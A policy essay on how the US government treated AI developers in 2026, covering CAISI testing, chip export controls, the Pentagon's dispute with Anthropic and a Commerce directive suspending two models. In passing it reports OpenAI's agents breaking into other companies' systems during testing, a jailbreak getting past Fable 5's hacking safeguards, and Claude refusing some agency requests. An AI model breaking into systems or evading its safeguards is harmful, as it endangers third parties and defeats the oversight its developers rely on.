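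The delay came from an informal request, which officials made two weeks after taking Anthropic's models offline and which OpenAI accepted. The framework played no part, because officials did not finish it until August. Fear of similar treatment is an obvious explanation for OpenAI's agreement, but the company also had its own reasons to cooperate. The Decoder reports that OpenAI called for mandatory testing by CAISI on the day Trump signed the order. It would have looked foolish refusing a voluntary version three weeks later.

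Anthropic made the most cautious release of the spring without any official requiring it to. It gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April and was expanding access to about 200 on the day of the order, according to Mondaq.

### What fear of catastrophe produced

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The founders of Google and Facebook never made a comparable statement about their products. Critics of platforms worried mostly about harms that built up slowly, such as lost privacy, and officials could always wait for more evidence.

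Fear of catastrophe is the main reason the government tests AI models. It shaped Biden's reporting requirement, which set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and the institute's choice of what to test. But these measures were not firmly established. Trump soon ended the requirement, and Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

A demonstration of AI's capabilities persuaded the government to act after warnings had failed to. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Within two months, an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation had ordered a testing scheme. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. The resulting scheme covers only the danger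 that officials had just seen for themselves.

It also deals with that danger only shortly before a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a review timed to a launch could easily come too late to prevent such an accident.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the national security framing favours secrecy and executive discretion and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The government neglected these same subjects when it dealt with platforms, and officials will learn nothing about them from the NSA's benchmark.

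### Restraint or control?

The tests arguably break with the platform era because officials now see some products before the public does, and have used that access to delay one. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further and argues that the government's actions amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October piece about the unpublished framework, so the two are not independent support. He considers Biden's reporting rules small by comparison. In practice he has a point, since those rules are not known to have delayed any model, while Trump's officials delayed GPT-5.6 with a request. But a licensing system implies a general practice, and the public evidence so far consists of that request and the export-control directive against Anthropic.

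The case for calling the policy deferential starts with officials' limited powers under the June order. They can tell a developer about a bad result, but the order gives them no power to refuse approval, as a drug regulator can, or to order a recall, as a car regulator can. Just Security argues that the order built a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but that the administration undermined it by refusing to make the review binding. Whether the government tests a product doesn't by itself determine how much it defers to the industry. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval to sell a new model, but they have to meet binding safety standards, and regulators can order a recall.

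Some people think it should stay that way. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that developers could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. It also argued that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic makes that worry plausible. But informal pressure can also be abused, and it is harder for a company to challenge in court than a written refusal.

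The text of the order is better described as deference, but control describes what happened in June and July at least as well. The table lists what might decide between the two descriptions.

| Event | If officials are deferring | If officials are in control | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses a review | It releases the model without penalty | Officials punish it or use another law | No clear case |
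| The 30 days run out | The developer releases the model | The developer waits for permission | None; GPT-5.6 came before the framework |
| Tests reveal a serious danger | The developer decides what to fix | Officials set conditions | None since CAISI stopped publishing |
| A developer picks early customers | It informs officials | Officials approve each one | Conflicting accounts of GPT-5.6 |

We would learn most if a developer refused to take part, but that may never happen. If every developer takes part, it could be because the scheme is useful and little burden to them, or because none dares to stay out. Documents would be easier to get. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These figures would not reveal how the NSA tests for hacking. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs in the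 House will be able to subpoena the figures if the White House does not volunteer them.

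## Do chip export controls disprove deference?

The government tests frontier models only with the developers' cooperation, but its controls on the chips that train those models are binding. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and anyone who knowingly ships them without one can go to prison. No federal measure against Google or Facebook between 2005 and 2016 was nearly as costly.

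The controls therefore count against any claim that Washington simply leaves AI companies alone. They may also count against the narrower claim that Washington lets developers judge the risks of their own models, depending on whom the controls restrain.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether a sale needs a licence based on the chip's computing power, its destination and its buyer.

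BIS measures a chip's computing power mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, well above the main threshold of 4,800. BIS also covers some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, so that buyers can't avoid the limit by combining many small chips.

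A chip above the threshold needs a licence if it is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also needs one if the buyer is headquartered in such a country, even if the chip is going to Malaysia. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed these applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning the default was to refuse them. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's chips.

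BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* explains that American firms need a licence to supply a listed company and will probably not get one. BIS can list a company without proving anything in court.

### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. It was meant to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons, surveillance and military AI, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule. The original rule took full effect within two weeks, and BIS asked for public comments afterwards. When companies complained, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. This is close to the opposite of the innovation-first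 framing, because officials regulated first and corrected their mistakes later.

BIS made at least one large mistake in the 2022 rule, which covered a powerful chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips and legally sold China two modified versions, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed condition and extended the licensing requirement to dozens of other countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, to fall outside the new limits.

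In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the "diffusion rule", which would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, while China and other embargoed countries could expect to be refused. Every other country would get a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

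The rule would also have restricted American companies. To get a general permit for building data centres abroad, a US cloud company would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies would have needed licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

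### The H20 and H200 decisions

Trump's officials at first tightened the controls, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence for the H20, which stopped sales of the chip. They reversed that decision in July and began issuing licences in August. Nvidia had warned that the halt would cut sales in its July quarter by $8 billion, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, a Reuters report. That is more than the $5 billion Facebook paid in its record privacy settlement, although Nvidia's figure measures lost sales rather than lost profit.

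In return for the licences, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The deal was legally questionable because the export statute forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, to approved Chinese customers. This time the government would take 25 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the chips travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where they are inspected and the government collects an import duty before they go on to China. The ban on export taxes probably explains this detour.

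Trump argued that the H200 sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025). His own Justice Department had recently described such chips as "integral to modern military applications". Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted by Fox News, pointed out that the 2018 export law is meant to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential.

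BIS put the change into a rule on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and similar chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- its sales of the chip to China will not exceed half of its sales to American customers
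- no American order will be delayed
- the buyer will screen its own customers
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips before they leave

BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did little to explain why it no longer presumed the chips too dangerous for China.

### Approved but not shipped

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that are normally secret. According to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of these. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military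 companies.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said in July that deliveries had begun but were "very few". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The lack of deliveries is poor evidence that Washington was being strict, because Beijing may have been discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that in December 2025 Chinese regulators were considering limiting imports to make companies buy domestic chips too.

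### Renting what they could not buy

Chinese companies could also rent time on restricted chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries. BIS had long advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on such rentals, effective three days later. It requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences too, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule also formally rescinded the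 diffusion rule.

The rule had an immediate effect. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers because the rule also tightened controls on chips they make to Chinese designs.

Whether the rule is lawful bears on why the gap stayed open so long. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned these rentals. If so, BIS let a business it could have stopped grow for three years. If its earlier advice was right, BIS could not act, and a court might find that it still cannot. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises that legal doubt and notes that the Treasury and the National Security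 Council directed the drafting of the rule, which suggests that the Commerce Department was reluctant.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. In 2024, American investigators began examining whether it had broken export rules. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

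BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. By then, *The New York Times* had reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with her. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also complained on television that Megaspeed was still not listed. China calls the spying allegation groundless. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

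Lau and colleagues relay a *Times* account that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. BIS had a power it could use without a trial, but it left that power unused while relying on Nvidia to police its own customer. Megaspeed had good reason to suspect trouble once its main supplier cut it off, which weakens the explanation that BIS held back to avoid alerting a suspect. BIS's inaction looks like deference, though friction between departments could also explain it.

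The listing may be weaker than usual. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, noticed that BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that other rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

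Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in his written statement of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. At the hearing, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know what Nvidia had done and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

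### Whom the controls restrain

The chip controls have mostly helped developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows which companies bear each measure and, separately, how it affects a frontier developer working in the United States.

| Measure | Who loses sales or access | Effect on a US developer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of October 2022 and 2023 | Chip companies and Chinese buyers | Holds back its Chinese competitors |
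| Diffusion rule (2025, never enforced) | Chip companies, US cloud companies and most foreign buyers | Would have limited where it could put chips and send model weights |
| H200 rule (January 2026) | Nobody, compared with the earlier ban | Strengthens Chinese competitors, but puts its own chip orders first |
| Rental rule (November 2026) | Overseas data centres and their Chinese customers | Holds back its Chinese competitors |

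Only the diffusion rule would have directly limited American developers' plans, and the Trump administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. (The use of export law against two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a separate matter.) None of the four measures requires a developer to test a model, report an accident or delay a release to the American public. A data centre in Malaysia needs permission to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company, but an American company can train a model on many times that number in the United States without federal permission.

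The US can impose strict export controls while deferring to companies at home, as it did in the platform era. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres because it believed their machines were supporting nuclear weapons research. That decision was far smaller than the controls imposed since 2022, but it was the same kind of measure, and it isn't evidence that the administration was strict with platforms such as Facebook.

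The controls do refute some common explanations for the lack of domestic rules. Officials who wanted to restrict AI chips wrote numerical limits and revised them about a year later, so the pace of the technology did not stop them. They were also willing to cost one of the country's most valuable companies billions of dollars. And they defined independence for the laboratory that checks H200 chips, which must be free of control by China or other embargoed countries and have no financial interest in any party to the sale, whereas the White House Accord leaves "independent" undefined for the auditors of frontier models.

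In 2018 Congress gave the president broad power over exports and let BIS make rules without first asking for comments. No statute gives him similar power over models sold at home. This is a good reason not to blame the president's officials for treating the two differently, but it does not excuse Congress, which could pass such a statute, or a president who has not asked for one.

The export controls therefore refute the broad claim that the US government defers to the AI industry as a whole, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that it defers to developers about harm to people at home. Officials have treated AI as dangerous enough to control when the threat is a rival state, but have mostly left developers to manage the risks of accidents, fraud and badly designed products.

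### Did Nvidia win deference?

Some critics see deference even in the chip policy, because officials loosened it after Nvidia lobbied them. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Huang before the H200 decision. Huang also met Trump two days before Reuters reported the first H20 licences.

But Trump was also bargaining with Beijing. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said at an October summit that he and Xi Jinping had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips. The H200 decision came after that summit. If Trump was trading chips for concessions, he was using Nvidia's exports for his own ends.

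He also kept control of the decision. Nvidia had to apply for each licence and accept limits on its sales, and it still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia had to persuade the government and could not decide for itself, so most of the H200 decision does not fit the definition of deference, though it may have been a mistake or even a case of regulatory capture. The 25 percent payment makes officials' motives harder to judge because it gives them a reason unrelated to security to approve sales.

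### The chip bills in Congress

Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill, would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. It passed his committee 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026), although the White House opposed it. A version circulated in November would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require some chips to report their location, and the MATCH Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

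In July lawmakers moved to put these three measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. The Nvidia affair then gave the chip measures new momentum, and House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the final text.

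Congress had not settled that text by 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. He runs an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, so his estimate may be optimistic. But including the measures in the defence bill improves their chances, because Trump wants its military spending and would find the bill hard to veto.

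In April 2018, senators of both parties also questioned Mark Zuckerberg in public after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but Congress then passed no privacy law. If Congress passes the chip measures within weeks of Huang's testimony, China will explain much of the difference, since in both scandals a powerful company had failed to control where something valuable ended up.

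## Has the government used binding power against an AI developer?

The chip controls mostly burden companies that sell to frontier developers, but in 2026 federal officials also used binding power against a developer. In February and March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government and from every defence contractor. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to take its two newest models offline. Both episodes count against the view that Washington leaves frontier developers to run their own affairs.

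### A dispute over two restrictions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, reached an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

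Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce its terms.

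In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth answered that no supplier should have a veto over the military. He had a point, since a commander can't be expected to call a software company during an operation. But the department could have bought a different model, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

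On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices designating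 it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### Two laws and two courts

The older law, a defence statute, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation under this law in March and struck it down on 27 August. Officials had justified it with a four-page memorandum that the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it. On 4 March, two days after calling the company hostile, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

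Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from trading with the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". But she left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

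The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers "any person", not just an adversary, and includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Challenges under it go straight to a federal appeals court, here the D.C. Circuit. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict.

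On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The court did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

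Katsas's concern has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it found out, and nobody has suggested malice, but a refusal during a battle could matter before anyone fixed it. But his reading also covers many other suppliers, because many build limits into their products. Anthropic argues that the court has turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Lawyers advising contractors take a similar but milder view. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict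 with what the government wants to do.

The two courts disagreed about the First Amendment. In California, Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. majority rejected the same accusation. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which is accurate for the statutory questions because the two statutes have different definitions.

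The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for their other business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

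### The directive of 12 June

In June the government used export law to restrict what Anthropic could offer its customers. That law also covers sharing controlled information with foreign nationals inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a chip designer in California lets an Iranian engineer on a work visa read controlled design files, for example, the company needs a licence, as if it had sent the files to Iran. The rule exists because an engineer can take knowledge home without taking any equipment. It normally exempts permanent residents and refugees.

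Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department directed it to suspend access for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported for Anadolu Agency. The directive did not formally require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

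The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a US official confirmed Commerce had issued the directive. The firm calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Most of what is public about the reason comes from Anthropic. The company said officials believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past the safeguards that limit its use for tasks such as finding security holes. Officials described the method only orally. As Anthropic understood it, a user asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws.

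Anthropic objected that the problem was minor and already known, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing. It had tested the safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before the launch. The company argued that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and outsiders can't judge whether it was without the government's evidence. Whatever the evidence, a ban based on nationality was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Officials may have been worried mainly about foreign armies and intelligence agencies, which would explain the choice. It seems at least as likely that they used export law because it lets Commerce decide what foreigners may receive, while no statute lets it recall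 an unsafe model.

Even that authority is open to doubt. The ordinary deemed-export rule covers controlled technology and source code, but someone who uses a chatbot over the internet receives only its answers, not the model's weights or code. A court might still have accepted the directive on other grounds, but Commerce lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days, before any court could rule, allowing both models to return. A lawsuit would also have been harder to win than the one in California, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual court review of agency decisions.

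Commerce seems to have acted out of a wider worry about hacking, though it may have been continuing the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reports that the Defense Department reaffirmed its designation in early June. But parts of the government had been working with Anthropic since April on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and later in June officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

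### What the government forced platforms to do

Federal officials coerced internet companies during the platform era too, mostly in secret. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government order communications companies to help it monitor people believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each person. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because they would also collect Americans' messages.

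The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. When Yahoo refused to comply while it appealed, the government asked the court to fine the company at least $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week. At that rate, the fines would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks. Yahoo complied in May and lost its appeal in August.

The public knew almost nothing about this. The appeals court released an edited opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name, and the government did not disclose the threatened fine until September 2014. By then Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had leaked documents that listed Google, Facebook and other large companies as sources for the same kind of surveillance.

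An even closer parallel to the Pentagon dispute came in February 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would disable security features on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after someone else unlocked the phone. Like Hegseth ten years later, officials wanted a company to remove a protection it considered essential.

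The government was never simply deferential to these companies. While it was threatening Yahoo with ruinous fines, it had no general law limiting what Yahoo could collect about its users for its own purposes. The lack of such a law suited the government's demands for data, since a company that stores more has more to hand over. That doesn't show that officials avoided privacy legislation to protect surveillance. But, as with the controls on chips, the government was firm about national security and still left the public to rely on the company's own judgement.

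### The end of deference, or leverage without rules?

The case that deference has ended rests mainly on what Commerce did in June. It interrupted access to what Anthropic called a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people, within days of the model's launch and before anyone had shown that it had caused harm. Federal officials never took Google's search engine or Facebook offline because they thought it unsafe, and when Yahoo had to hand over data, its customers could still use their email. After June, other developers could see that officials might interrupt their models too. A government that can do this hardly needs a licensing law, and a developer would be foolish to ignore its requests.

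The February and March measures are weaker evidence. The government was partly a customer rejecting a supplier's terms, as any customer may. Where it went further, a court found that it was punishing a critic. Either way, officials wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions and were not trying to protect the public from its products. A developer that gave in would have had fewer safeguards.

Most of the measures have also failed or lapsed:

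| Measure in 2026 | What it prohibited | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Blocked by the California court for the agencies that acted on it |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any business between defence contractors and Anthropic | Struck down |
| Designation under the defence statute, March | Supplying sensitive national security systems | Struck down |
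| Designation under the 2018 act, March | Use of Claude in Defense Department work | In force, with the rehearing request pending at last report |
| Commerce directive, 12 June | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |

The only measure still in force concerns what the Pentagon buys. None of the five measures is a rule that applies to other developers or to Anthropic's next model. This is also the main difference from Yahoo's case, in which Congress had written a law covering every provider and a judge ordered Yahoo to comply before it faced any penalty. The court's secrecy made it a poor safeguard for the public, but Yahoo at least knew what the law required. In 2026, officials singled out one developer, which had to go to court afterwards.

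Trade groups that usually resist regulation filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. In April Matt Schruers of CCIA, an association that wants Congress to override state AI laws, complained that the Pentagon's actions and the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend them created "substantial business uncertainty", according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

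The government's response to OpenAI's July incident is the best evidence that deference has not ended. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which is more serious than a reported jailbreak that had not been shown to hurt anyone. If officials had begun to judge for themselves whether frontier models were safe, we would expect them to have acted at least as firmly as they did in June. The FTC later demanded documents, but no federal agency is known to have ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model or change how it tests its models. OpenAI decided on its own which work to pause and when to resume it.

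On this evidence, 2026 is better described as a year of executive leverage without general rules than as the end of deference. Officials can stop a developer if they are alarmed enough and can find a law broad enough to use. Otherwise, developers still decide when a model is safe to release. A defender of the administration could answer that regulation often begins this way, with officials improvising in an emergency and writing rules once they understand the problem. Rules may still follow, but Trump has not asked Congress for the "statutory process" for blocking unsafe releases that Anthropic itself wanted in June.

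With rules, companies would at least know how to comply. Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon by deleting two restrictions from a contract. It could not have prevented the June directive so easily, because the government has published no standard for how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, and Anthropic believes no developer can currently make a model completely resistant.

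## Was restraint toward platforms a mistake, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

People who want Congress to replace this kind of improvised pressure with general rules often cite social media as a warning. At the May 2023 hearing where Sam Altman asked for licensing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed on social media and now had to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real", as Carlton and Neikrie report. His argument holds only if leaving the platforms alone was a mistake and AI is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

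### Did anyone know what better rules would be?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes both assumptions. Its paper *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* asks whether the law should have made platforms stricter or more lenient in removing controversial material, whether ending targeted advertising would have been worth paying a subscription fee, and whether banning children would have protected them or cut them off from friends. Policymakers still disagree about these questions, so ITIF doubts they could have settled them 20 years ago, when they knew less.

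On speech this is a good argument. More evidence would not have resolved the parties' dispute after 2016, because they wanted opposite things.

The argument is weaker on privacy, where ITIF itself says Congress "should have passed a national privacy law years ago". It blames the deadlock on disputes over whether people could sue, whether federal law would override state laws, and whether companies would need consent in advance or could just offer an opt-out. But Congress settled all three in its 1998 law on children's data, which left enforcement to officials, overrode inconsistent state laws and required parental consent.

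Legislators can also regulate how platforms make decisions without agreeing on what those decisions should be. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) describes European rules that require companies to explain how their algorithms recommend content, label political advertisements, and disclose which posts they remove and why. American courts might strike down some of these duties under the First Amendment, but European governments agreed on them despite disagreeing about speech.

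ITIF adds that the companies learned from their mistakes. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the board that Meta set up to review its content decisions, agree that moderation has improved. But they say that scandals forced the companies to take safety more seriously, and they describe failures that include the use of Meta's services to incite violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Companies that learn by trial and error may harm other people in the process.

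### Did light regulation make Silicon Valley?

Restraint could still have been the right policy if the companies would not have grown without it. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, argues that American officials deliberately helped internet companies in the 1990s by limiting their liability and mostly leaving privacy unregulated. He imagines a venture capital firm deciding in about 2005 whether to invest $100 million in a loss-making site where millions of people share photos and videos. If the site were liable for its users' copyright violations, damages and legal fees could use up the whole investment. American law removed much of that risk, so investors could keep funding such a company until it made money.

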